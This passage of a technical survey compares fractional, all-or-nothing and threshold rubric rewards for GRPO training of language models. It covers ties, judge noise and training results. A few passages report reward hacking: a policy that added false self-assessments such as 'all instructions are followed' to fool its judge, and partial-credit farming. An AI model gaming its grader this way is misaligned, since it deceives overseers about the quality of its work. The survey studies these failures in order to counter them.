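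*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this cancellation as a flaw in GRPO. With two responses and two yes/no rewards, the totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all produce the same pair of advantages, although meeting both requirements should earn more than meeting one.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) bounds how much dividing by a group's standard deviation can amplify differences in reward. The paper trains models to recommend items, and its averaged reward depends on how many of the people asked had named the item. For 0/1 rewards in groups of eight, the standard deviation of an untied group is between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it is within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant. For an average over $n$ people, the division can amplify one person's vote $n$-fold. A recommendation that one person in 40 named can get the same advantage as one that all 40 named.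 One run with the averaged reward became unstable after about 850 steps. A run with a different model and a control on length trained normally and did as well as the 0/1 reward, so the paper treats the bound as a worst case. The same arithmetic applies to an average over criteria, where the division also amplifies differences that come only from a judge's mistakes.

A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. In the first row of the table, the best response then has an advantage of 0.125 under the fractional rule and 0.875 under the all-or-nothing rule, so the size of the reward gap affects the advantage again. Liu and colleagues tested this variant on a task where a model calls software tools. The model trained with it improved as much on correctness as the one trained with their own method, GDPO, but failed to learn the required format.

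GDPO normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. In a group of two where one response meets neither criterion, the other gets twice the advantage for meeting both as for meeting only one. GDPO can also break some ties in the total. Suppose two of four responses meet only criterion 1, the third meets only criterion 2, and the fourth meets only criterion 3. Every fractional reward is 1/3, but GDPO gives the last two responses higher advantages because fewer responses meet their criteria. A tie remains if two responses meet only the first of two criteria and a third meets only the second, because each response's normalized rewards cancel exactly.

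### Replacing tied groups

Researchers who want to keep a strict reward can try to keep tied groups out of the batch. The best-known method is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO*. The policy writes a group of responses for each prompt, and the training code discards groups in which every response is right or every response is wrong, then samples new prompts until the batch is full. *DAPO* added dynamic sampling as the last of several changes to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, and the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50. The paper reports that overall training time hardly changed, because the model needed fewer steps.

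If a share $T$ of groups tie, filling a batch with untied groups takes $1/(1-T)$ times as many groups on average. The factor is 2 for seven criteria and $p = 0.7$, but about 157 for 20 criteria and the same $p$. Three later papers, all on mathematics with smaller models, found substantial overhead. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the full DAPO method with GRPO, while *LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested dynamic sampling.

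| Comparison | Model | Cost, GRPO | Cost with dynamic sampling | Average score, GRPO | Average score with dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 528 GPU hours | 905 GPU hours | 37.9 | 39.8 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 573,000 responses | 1,260,000 responses | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 369,000 responses | 768,000 responses | 45.2 | 45.6 |
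| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 128,000 prompts | 392,000 prompts | 66.4 | 63.6 |

The last row shows the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, and the other rows show average accuracy. These results don't directly contradict *DAPO*'s claim about training time. Zhao and colleagues and Hu and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so a method that needs fewer steps could not save time by stopping early. But the gains are small for roughly double or triple the sampling.

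Another approach uses less compute by predicting which prompts will tie before the policy writes any responses. In DEPO, Zhao and colleagues train a small text classifier alongside the policy to predict its success rate on each prompt. For the first 100 steps, the classifier trains without filtering prompts. After that, the policy writes responses only to prompts with a predicted success rate between 0.2 and 0.8. DEPO averaged 39.4 in 530 GPU hours, close to DAPO's score with the same compute as GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it beat GRPO by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

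Repeatedly choosing prompts that worked before can leave much of the training set unused. Liang and colleagues therefore divide each batch between prompts that recently gave mixed results and prompts that are new or recently tied. They choose among the second kind based on the policy's success on similar prompts, using the model's internal representations to measure similarity. Their method scored 39.2 and 47.5 with the two models in the table, without generating extra responses.

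Filtering recovers no information from the discarded prompts, and with a strict rubric it could discard many of them. For a response to have a 20–80% chance of meeting all 20 independent criteria, the policy must already meet each one about 92–99% of the time. A filter like DEPO's would leave out prompts with long rubrics until the policy had nearly mastered them.

### Finding a signal inside tied groups

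Other methods keep the tied groups and compare or improve the responses in another way. Hu and colleagues treat the two kinds of tie differently. When responses are correct, they add a bonus that favors those that differ most from earlier correct ones. When every response is wrong, the policy later restarts from a partial answer that it wrote with relatively little uncertainty. Together, these changes raised average accuracy from 47.1% to 52.0%, but restarting alone added only 0.9 points. That is discouraging for all-or-nothing rubrics, because their main problem is groups without a perfect response.

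*EP-GRPO* instead builds a signal for each token by comparing the policy's probabilities with those of the reference model. In a tied group, the raw reward sets the sign of this signal, so training can still penalize the responses when all eight fail. However, the signal adds no information about which criteria the responses met.

*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gets more information from hard problems by splitting them into sub-questions with checkable answers. A correct sub-answer earns credit only if all the earlier ones are also correct. A response that gets the first, second and fourth of four sub-questions right, but misses the third, earns credit for only the first two. This raised average accuracy to 65.9%, from 55.8% with GRPO on final answers alone. Restoring partial credit helps with ties, and the fixed order stops the policy from skipping a hard step and collecting credit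 for later ones.

More signal from very hard prompts is not always useful. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, problems that the starting model failed in all eight attempts were the least useful for training, and a mix of easy and medium problems did better than the full dataset. The policy sometimes solved hard problems by accident. In one geometry problem, it gave the correct answer, 40, with no reasoning. A lone success like this gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. Such accidents should be rarer with a strict rubric than with a check of the final answer, if the rubric's criteria also cover the reasoning.

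## Theory: what each rule pays a model to do

Tie counts measure how often a prompt gives GRPO something to learn from, but not what the policy learns. What it learns depends on how much the expected reward rises when the policy improves on one criterion. This section calls that increase the criterion's marginal reward.

### The payment for one criterion

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a response meets criterion $i$. The expected fractional reward is the average of these probabilities, so every criterion has the same payment:

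$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{frac}}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{frac}}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{1}{n}$$

When criteria are weighted, meeting one adds its share of the total weight to the reward. With or without weights, the amount added does not depend on how well the policy does on the other criteria. Bhattarai and colleagues present this as a strength, because missing a criterion lowers the reward by exactly that criterion's share.

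Under the all-or-nothing rule, the other criteria matter. If the policy meets the criteria independently, the expected reward is the product of the probabilities, and the payment for one criterion is the product of all the others:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{all}}] = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p_j, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{all}}]}{\partial p_i} = \prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* derives this formula for conjunctive groups. An all-or-nothing reward is the case where a single group contains the whole rubric.

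Suppose a policy meets two criteria 90% of the time and a third only 20% of the time.

| Criterion | Probability | Payment, fractional | Payment, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.81 |

Raising the third probability from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.033 to the expected fractional reward and 0.081 to the expected all-or-nothing reward. Under the all-or-nothing rule, improving the weakest criterion always adds the most, because the gain per unit increase in $p_i$ is the chance of a perfect response divided by $p_i$. A weighted sum could match these proportions by giving the third criterion 69% of the weight. But fixed weights would still favor that criterion after the policy had mastered it, while the all-or-nothing gains even out as the criterion catches up with the others.

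The drawback is that all-or-nothing rewards give little incentive to improve on one criterion when the policy is weak on many others. If a rubric has ten criteria and the policy meets nine of them independently with probability 0.7 each, meeting the tenth raises the expected reward by $0.7^9$, or 0.04, compared with 0.1 under the fractional rule. The all-or-nothing gain is larger only if the probabilities of meeting the other criteria multiply to more than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of criteria. When those probabilities are equal, each must exceed 0.58 for a rubric of three criteria, 0.77 for ten and 0.85 for twenty.

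GRPO's normalization makes up some of the difference. In a large group, the average update is the gradient of the expected reward divided by the reward's standard deviation, which is small under all-or-nothing rewards when perfect responses are rare. If the tenth criterion has a probability of 0.2, this division raises the expected gain from meeting it from 0.04 to 0.45 under all-or-nothing rewards, and from 0.1 to 0.70 under partial credit. But with only eight responses, 94% of groups contain no perfect response, and all-or-nothing rewards give no signal in those groups.

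These formulas assume independence. More generally, the all-or-nothing rule rewards an improvement on one criterion only in responses that meet all the others. If the policy learns the hard criterion only in responses that fail another criterion, its reward does not increase, whereas the fractional rule rewards the improvement in any response.

Training runs don't clearly show whether these incentives determine what a policy learns first. The formula suggests that under a conjunctive reward, a policy should complete groups that lack one criterion before those that lack several. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found this order in its medical runs, but it also found it in policies trained on a weighted sum. The order may therefore arise simply because nearly complete groups are easier to finish.

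### Unequal effort

Rewarding criteria equally is a problem when some take more effort to learn than others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses this to explain partial-credit farming. If a decision about urgent care earns no more reward than a reminder to drink water, a policy that maximizes expected reward has no incentive to learn to make the decision.

Suppose a rubric has two easy criteria, each met with probability 0.5, and a hard one met with probability 0.2. A fixed amount of training can raise the probability of an easy criterion by 0.04 or that of the hard one by 0.01. Under the fractional rule, training on an easy criterion raises the expected reward four times as much as training on the hard one, no matter how low the hard one's probability is. Under the all-or-nothing rule, training on an easy criterion at first raises the expected reward by 0.004, compared with 0.0025 for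 the hard one, and the hard one gives the larger gain once both easy probabilities pass 0.8. The all-or-nothing rule therefore still favors the easy criteria at first, but it shifts the advantage to the hard one sooner.

A sum also eventually makes harder criteria worth pursuing, because the policy runs out of easy ones. This would happen quickly with three criteria, but the medical, writing and dialogue rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* have 27 to 32 criteria each, so the easy ones last much longer.

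The sum can even reward a policy for getting worse at the hard criterion. Suppose extra advice raises the two easy probabilities from 0.9 to 1 but buries the urgent recommendation, lowering the hard probability from 0.2 to 0.1. The expected fractional reward rises from 0.67 to 0.70, while the expected all-or-nothing reward falls from 0.16 to 0.10. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar imbalance by editing answers before any training, but cautions that the training algorithm may not follow an incentive in the reward.

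### Thresholds

A threshold reward has different incentives from both the fractional and the all-or-nothing reward. If a response must meet at least $k$ criteria, improving one criterion changes the outcome only when the response meets exactly $k-1$ of the others:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\tau}]}{\partial p_i} = P(\text{exactly } k-1 \text{ of the other criteria are met})$$

The table gives the rewards for a rubric of seven criteria when a response must meet at least five to pass. The policy meets six of the criteria with probability 0.9 each and the seventh with probability 0.1.

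| Criterion | Fractional | Threshold (5 of 7) | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six easy ones | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| The hard one | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

The threshold rewards an easy criterion three times as much as the hard one, so it is worse than a plain average at directing effort to the hard criterion. If the policy never met the hard criterion, its pass rate would fall only from 89.6% to 88.6%. If it met the six easy criteria every time, meeting the hard one would add no reward, since every response would already pass.

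The direction of this incentive depends on how good the policy is. Improving a hard criterion usually raises the expected reward more than improving an easy one when most responses fall short of the threshold. Once most responses pass, improving an easy criterion raises it more, because meeting easy criteria reliably helps a response pass despite an occasional miss.

Weights can prevent the policy from dropping a particular criterion. If passing requires 71% of the total weight, any response that misses a criterion worth more than 29% fails. A rubric can have at most three criteria that heavy, so weighting can't protect a long list of essential ones.

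### Reward ambiguity

When criteria have equal weights, many patterns of verdicts earn the same fractional reward. With seven criteria, for example, 35 patterns score 4/7. *Rubrics to Tokens* criticizes this reward ambiguity.

Suppose a rubric for medical answers has three criteria for urgency and three for lifestyle advice. One answer meets the urgency criteria but misses the lifestyle ones, and another does the reverse. Both get the same advantage, which GRPO applies to every token in each answer, including the parts that failed. If the criteria matter equally, applying one advantage to the whole answer mostly slows learning, because tokens that help meet a criterion still appear in higher-scoring answers on average. But if some criteria matter more than others, scoring the two answers equally is a mistake that more training won't correct.

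Unequal weights break some ties between responses and create others. In the scheme used by Gunjal and colleagues, an important criterion (0.7) and an optional one (0.3) together weigh as much as an essential one (1.0), so a response that misses only the essential criterion ties with one that misses only the other two.

A sum also ignores how criteria depend on one another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticizes it for treating the rubric as an unordered checklist. If a rubric asks for the right diagnosis and a clear treatment plan, a response with the wrong diagnosis can still earn credit for explaining its plan clearly, while an all-or-nothing reward would give it no credit.

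However, the all-or-nothing reward is unambiguous only when it is 1. A reward of 0 on seven criteria could come from any of the other 127 patterns of verdicts. Bhattarai and colleagues argue that a rubric measures a response in detail even when different patterns get the same score. That detail may help a person who inspects the verdicts, but they acknowledge that the training algorithm receives only the score.

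Some of the lost information can be recovered. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* uses a method from educational testing to estimate a response's quality from which criteria it met and how difficult each one is. Among pairs of responses that met the same number of criteria, one version of this reward gave the two responses different scores in 83% of pairs on medical prompts and 39% on science prompts. These figures don't measure how often the better response scored higher.

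### What strictness cannot fix

If no criterion in the rubric mentions a fault, such as padding or unnecessary medical tests, no formula can penalize it directly. Padding can still raise the reward if it helps to meet a listed criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* acknowledges that omissions from the rubric limit its own conjunctive groups. A better judge doesn't solve the problem, because it only applies the same list more accurately. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model even when a strong judge had supplied the training rewards.

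The obvious remedy is to add a criterion that covers the fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added one to every medical rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness, the paper's score on the physicians' criteria that the policy had not trained on, rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with a weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with the paper's own grouped rubrics. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check.

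The same experiment shows why adding criteria to an all-or-nothing rubric is risky. The training judge marked the new criterion unmet in 54% of the untrained model's answers, and a second judge considered about half of a sample of those verdicts unwarranted. If the sample is representative, the training judge wrongly failed roughly 28% of answers on this criterion. These answers lost only part of their credit in the actual runs, but an all-or-nothing rule would have given them all 0.

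Errors in the rubric also do more harm under a stricter rule. If a criterion is impossible to meet, or two criteria contradict each other, the all-or-nothing reward is 0 for every response. Under the fractional rule, an impossible criterion lowers every response's reward by the same amount, so it has no effect on GRPO's advantages. If the threshold is five criteria out of seven, a response can still pass when two are impossible. A criterion that requires a false statement does harm under any rule. With a fractional reward, an accurate response can still earn most of the credit, but with an all-or-nothing reward, only a response that makes the false statement can earn anything.

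Such errors are a realistic concern when language models write the rubrics. The instructions for regrouping criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* warn that some items may be mutually exclusive or wrong. He and colleagues, who use an all-or-nothing reward, trained a model to write their rubrics. Its criteria matched those of human experts with an F1 score of 0.790, so it left out some of the experts' criteria, added others, or both.

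Finally, a strict rule can increase the reward for deceiving the judge. If a response meets only nine of ten criteria, persuading the judge that it meets the tenth adds 0.1 to the fractional reward but 1 to the all-or-nothing reward. In early experiments by He and colleagues, the policy misled the judge by adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. They trained a better judge and added two criteria to every rubric, one against artifacts like long self-evaluations and one against responses that break off mid-sentence. They report that the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments.

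The reward also depends on whether code or the judge enforces the conjunction. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined about 53,000 criteria that a training judge had wrongly marked as met. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response satisfied only some. Multiplying separate verdicts in code avoids this mistake. In the training runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, however, the judge gives a single verdict on each group, so the reward's strictness depends on how strictly the judge reads the group.

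### Judge noise

Judge errors also reduce how much reward a model gains by meeting a criterion. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's reward gain as the difference between its average score when a response truly meets it and when it doesn't. A perfect judge with yes/no verdicts would have a gain of 1. Under a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds its weight multiplied by its gain to the reward, on average, so criteria with equal weights can add different amounts. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gain on yes/no verdicts averaged 0.71 and varied considerably between criteria.

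Fan and colleagues corrected for these differences by using the true labels to give every criterion the same gain, but the share of response groups that the judge's continuous scores ranked entirely correctly fell from 75% to 70%. One reason is that dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's score.

Researchers disagree about which reward rule copes better with noise. Bhattarai and colleagues argue that a sum averages it out. If the errors on $n$ equally weighted criteria are independent, have a mean of zero and each have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the total reward is

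$$\text{Var}(\text{noise}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

He and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that fractional rewards may have done worse in their experiments partly because the judge is inaccurate on some criteria, though they did not test this.

To compare the two claims, suppose the judge has a 5% chance of getting each of ten verdicts wrong, whether the correct answer is yes or no, and that its errors are independent. A perfect response then scores 0 under the all-or-nothing rule 40% of the time, because a single wrong "no" reduces the reward to 0. Its fractional reward averages 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The table shows how often each rule ranks two responses correctly.

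| Criteria truly met | Fractional: right order | Tie | Wrong order | All-or-nothing: right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 9 | 70% | 23% | 7% | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| 10 and 6 | over 99% | under 1% | under 0.1% | 60% | 40% | under 0.1% |
| 6 and 4 | 92% | 7% | 1% | under 0.1% | nearly 100% | under 0.1% |

The fractional rule ranks more pairs correctly in every row, which supports Bhattarai and colleagues. But when the responses differ by only one criterion, it also ranks the worse response first more often. Averaging over ten criteria reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of about three, but the reward for any one criterion by a factor of ten. A difference of one criterion is therefore much harder to distinguish from the noise than a large difference in quality.

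He and colleagues' suspicion is most plausible when the responses are equally flawed. If two responses each truly meet six criteria, the all-or-nothing rule almost always correctly ties them at 0, while the fractional rule gives them different rewards 54% of the time, purely by chance. In a group of such responses, all the reward differences are noise, and dividing by the standard deviation scales them up to full-sized advantages. The fractional rule is therefore noisier in these groups, but the all-or-nothing rule loses more information when the group contains a perfect response or large differences in quality.

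Real judges are often worse than this example assumes, and they don't err equally in both directions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared several judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. The percentages are shares of all verdicts.

| Judge | Domain | Wrongly marked met | Wrongly marked unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 2.4% |
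| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% |

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable reward checks, also concludes that rubric judges err mostly by accepting criteria that responses don't meet. According to *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), such errors can reinforce responses that fail the rubric, whereas wrongly rejecting a criterion withholds credit and can slow learning. That paper's experiments did not measure either effect.

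Errors may also be less independent than the averaging argument requires, and Bhattarai and colleagues note that correlated or systematic errors do not average out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the weak judge wrongly accepted about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. If a judge regularly accepts a vague mention in place of a specific claim, a policy can learn to write vague mentions, and adding criteria of the same kind only gives it more chances to earn credit for them.

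## Head-to-head training runs in instruction following and code

Knowing what each reward encourages in theory isn't enough to tell which one trains the better model. Three papers tested this by training the same models with each reward under otherwise identical settings. Two cover instruction following, where the criteria come from the user's request, and the third covers programming, where each unit test is a criterion. The all-or-nothing reward did better in most of these comparisons, though often by small margins and usually on metrics that count only perfect responses.

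### Three rewards on AdvancedIF

He et al. (November 2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick on prompts from human annotators, using their own model to write the rubrics and their fine-tuned judge to grade the responses. They tested the results on AdvancedIF, which has more than 1,600 prompts. Some are single requests with many instructions, some depend on earlier turns of a conversation, and some test whether the model obeys a system prompt (standing instructions that apply to the whole conversation). OpenAI's o3-mini graded the test responses, so the trained model's score was less likely to gain from mistakes peculiar to the training judge.

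The score is the percentage of responses that meet every criterion, averaged over the three kinds of prompt.

| Training reward | AdvancedIF score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.4 | |
| Fractional | 53.6 | +2.2 |
| Hybrid (half fractional, half all-or-nothing) | 55.7 | +4.3 |
| All-or-nothing | 58.1 | +6.7 |

He and colleagues think the all-or-nothing reward won because it pushes the model to meet every criterion, which is also what the benchmark measures. They also suspect that the judge's errors contributed, as the previous section described. They call the comparison preliminary. It covers only AdvancedIF and leaves out the share of criteria met, the metric on which a fractional reward should do best.

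The strict run may also have gained partly by suppressing self-praise and cut-off responses more firmly. Every rubric included the two added criteria against this kind of cheating. On a rubric with seven other criteria, failing one of these two removes a ninth of the fractional reward but all of the all-or-nothing reward.

With about 1,600 test prompts, the difference between two of these scores has a standard error of roughly 1.8 points. The 4.5-point gap between the all-or-nothing and fractional rewards is probably too large to come from the choice of prompts, but the 2.4-point gap between the all-or-nothing and hybrid rewards could easily come from it. The standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, and He and colleagues give only one score per reward.

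### How the hybrid reward works

The hybrid reward is the average of the other two:

$$R_{\text{hybrid}} = \frac{1}{2} R_{\text{all}} + \frac{1}{2} R_{\text{frac}}$$

On a seven-criterion rubric, each of the first six criteria that a response meets adds 0.07 to this reward, and the seventh adds 0.57 because it also earns the all-or-nothing half. The table shows the GRPO advantages for the four responses to the hiking prompt.

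| Response | Criteria met | Fractional advantage | Hybrid reward | Hybrid advantage | All-or-nothing advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | +1.07 | 1.000 | +1.63 | +1.73 |
| B | 6 | +0.53 | 0.429 | −0.17 | −0.58 |
| C | 5 | 0.00 | 0.357 | −0.39 | −0.58 |
| D | 2 | −1.60 | 0.143 | −1.07 | −0.58 |

The hybrid reinforces only the perfect response, as the all-or-nothing rule does, but it also ranks the other three, as the fractional rule does. When a group contains no perfect response, every hybrid reward is half the fractional one, so the hybrid and fractional rules give the same update.

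The hybrid scored lower than the all-or-nothing reward, even though it seems to combine the advantages of both rules by giving partial credit only when the policy can't yet produce a perfect response. Assuming that Meta's internal training software normalizes rewards as GRPO does, the extra distinctions among imperfect responses did not help in this run and may have hurt.

The hybrid's score is uncertain because its scores on the three kinds of prompt average 52.8, not the reported 55.7. If 52.8 is correct, the hybrid did slightly worse than the fractional reward, and we can't conclude that performance rises steadily with strictness. The all-or-nothing reward beats the hybrid either way. Two of the fractional run's category scores may also have been swapped, but that would not affect their average. The comparison between the all-or-nothing and fractional rewards uses averages that match their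 category scores.

### Three smaller models

*Rubrics to Tokens* compared the same two rewards on three much smaller instruction-tuned models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.2-3B. The training prompts came from HiR-16K, a collection of requests with several constraints each. Each model trained for 500 steps with eight responses per group. DeepSeek-V3 judged the constraints that programs could not check, and was instructed to answer "no" if a response had even a minor inaccuracy. The table gives the percentage of responses that met every constraint on each of four benchmarks.

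| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Fractional | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | IFEval | 83.4 | 84.3 | 83.0 |
| | IFBench | 31.0 | 32.3 | 33.0 |
| | MulDimIF | 56.1 | 74.4 | 74.3 |
| | AdvancedIF | 44.3 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 69.7 | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| | IFBench | 25.9 | 28.2 | 32.0 |
| | MulDimIF | 51.1 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| | AdvancedIF | 29.5 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B | IFEval | 70.6 | 68.2 | 76.2 |
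| | IFBench | 21.8 | 23.8 | 24.2 |
| | MulDimIF | 35.4 | 56.9 | 66.8 |
| | AdvancedIF | 33.4 | 36.3 | 35.3 |

The large gains on MulDimIF are partly a matter of practice, because HiR-16K includes training examples from the same source.

The all-or-nothing reward produced higher scores in nine of these 12 comparisons, but its advantage varied widely between models. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the advantage was 4.3 points on Llama3.2-3B, 2.2 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 on Qwen3-4B. The fractional reward did better on IFEval with Qwen3-4B, where the all-or-nothing reward left the model slightly worse than before training. It also did better on AdvancedIF with Llama3.2-3B and, by a negligible margin, on MulDimIF with Qwen3-4B.

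He and colleagues found that all-or-nothing rewards led by 4.5 points on AdvancedIF. With the smaller models, they led by 1.3 and 1.2 points in two comparisons and trailed by 1.0 in another. The comparison with He and colleagues is rough because the training prompts, rubrics and judge also differ, so we can't attribute the change to model size. Still, the benefit seems smaller or less reliable than the Maverick result alone suggests.

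### The unstable Llama run

The two largest gaps in the table, about 8 points on IFEval and 10 on MulDimIF, come from one fractional run that went wrong. Partway through training, Llama3.2-3B's accuracy on its training prompts dropped sharply. At the same time, its word choice became more random, it moved quickly away from the reference model, and more of its updates hit the limit on how much the policy can change at once. Its IFEval score was lower after training than before.

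*Rubrics to Tokens* suggests that reward ambiguity caused the instability, but that can't be the whole cause, because both Qwen models trained on the same kind of reward and improved on every benchmark. The Llama runs also used slightly different limits on policy updates. Repeating the run with other random seeds would show whether the fractional reward regularly destabilizes this model or this run was unlucky. Excluding Llama3.2-3B, the all-or-nothing reward still leads in six of eight comparisons, but by an average of only 1.2 points.

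### Credit for individual tokens

The main purpose of *Rubrics to Tokens* was to test a way of adding more detail to either reward, by giving the tokens in a response different advantages. The paper trains a second model, called a discriminator, to estimate how relevant each token is to each constraint. If the response meets the constraint, its relevant tokens get positive credit, and if it doesn't, they get negative credit. The method normalizes this credit across the tokens of the response and averages it over the constraints. Half of the result is then added to the ordinary advantage:

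$$A_{i,t} = A_i + 0.5\,A^{\text{token}}_{i,t}$$

For example, if a story must not contain the word "ride" but does, most of the negative credit falls on that word and the words around it.

Token-level credit improved results with both fractional and all-or-nothing rewards on every model and benchmark, including the scores for the share of constraints met. The Llama run with fractional rewards also became stable. The discriminator increased the compute needed to train Qwen3-4B by 8.5%. Its accuracy matters, because random token weights lowered that model's IFEval score to 70.4, compared with 83.0 under ordinary all-or-nothing training.

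The improvement also narrowed the all-or-nothing reward's average lead across the 12 full-compliance comparisons from 2.2 points to 0.9. On AdvancedIF, the fractional reward became the better one for both Qwen models. This is some evidence that ambiguity was hurting the fractional reward, although much of the narrowing came from fixing the unstable run.

With token-level credit, the all-or-nothing version is no longer purely all-or-nothing. Even if all eight responses fail, the credit still reinforces the parts that met a constraint and discourages the parts that broke one. It averages to zero within each response, so it can't reward a whole response for being less bad than the others. The policy therefore gets feedback on individual constraints but can't earn a higher overall reward by meeting one constraint at the expense of another.

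### Unit tests as criteria

In programming tasks, researchers can compare the two rewards without the noise of a language-model judge. A unit test runs a program on one input and checks the output, so the share of tests passed is a fractional reward. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this reward, which they call the pass rate, with an all-or-nothing reward for passing every test.

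The training set had 3,521 problems from two collections, LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench, and the test set had 403 later ones. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem. Besides GRPO, the experiments used RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in the group but does not divide by the standard deviation.

Their metric is pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes every test. If $c$ of $n$ sampled programs are correct, the estimate for a problem is

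$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@16 shows how many problems the model can solve at all in 16 attempts.

| Model | Algorithm | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, fractional | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
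| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

On pass@1, the two rewards differ by more than 0.3 points only for Qwen3-4B, where the all-or-nothing reward does better. On pass@16, the fractional reward does about 2 points worse in all four settings.

In the DeepSeek model's GRPO runs, the fractional reward was clearly ahead early in training, but its lead later shrank. The early lead was weaker with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies small differences between partly correct programs when fully correct ones are rare. Someone limited to a short training run might therefore still prefer partial credit.

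The DeepSeek model also learned to solve nearly the same problems under both rewards. In the GRPO runs, 97 of the 3,521 training problems were solved by only one of the two models, 52 by the all-or-nothing model and 45 by the fractional model. On the test set, the all-or-nothing model alone solved 15 problems and the fractional model alone solved eight. If the rewards were equally good, a test-set split at least this uneven would occur about 21% of the time. The pass@16 result is therefore weak evidence in any one setting. It is more convincing because its direction is the same in all four settings, though they all use the same test problems.

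### Reweighting and switching

Li and colleagues tried two ways of improving partial credit, using the DeepSeek model and GRPO. One gave harder tests more weight, an idea taken from Xiaomi's MiMo model. To set the weights, they sorted each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard by how often programs from three models passed them. They could not copy MiMo's reward exactly because Xiaomi had not published all the details.

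The other was a two-stage reward. The model trained on the pass rate for the first 256 steps, then on the all-or-nothing reward for the remaining 512. This is meant to give partial credit while correct programs are rare and remove it before the policy converges on partially correct ones.

| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 40.6 | 57.6 |
| Fractional | 40.9 | 55.6 |
| Fractional, harder tests weighted more | 40.4 | 55.3 |
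| Two-stage | 40.6 | 57.8 |

Reweighting did not help. The two-stage reward did as well as the all-or-nothing reward, so the early partial credit neither helped nor hurt in the end. Li and colleagues tried only one switching point and kept the other training settings fixed for every reward, so a better-tuned schedule might do more.

### When a higher score is a worse guide

Li and colleagues ruled out the possibility that rewarding the pass rate failed to produce better models because programs tend to pass all their tests or none. Among untied groups in the DeepSeek run, 77.5% had at least three different rewards, and 47.2% of the programs had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1.

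They then examined where the signal pushed the policy. Using an early checkpoint from the fractional run, they chose 392 problems on which none of the 16 sampled programs was fully correct. These are the groups in which partial credit should help most. For each problem, they obtained a correct program from a stronger model, applied one small update based on the pass rates, and measured how much more probable the correct program became:

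$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y_{\text{correct}} \mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta}(y_{\text{correct}} \mid x)$$

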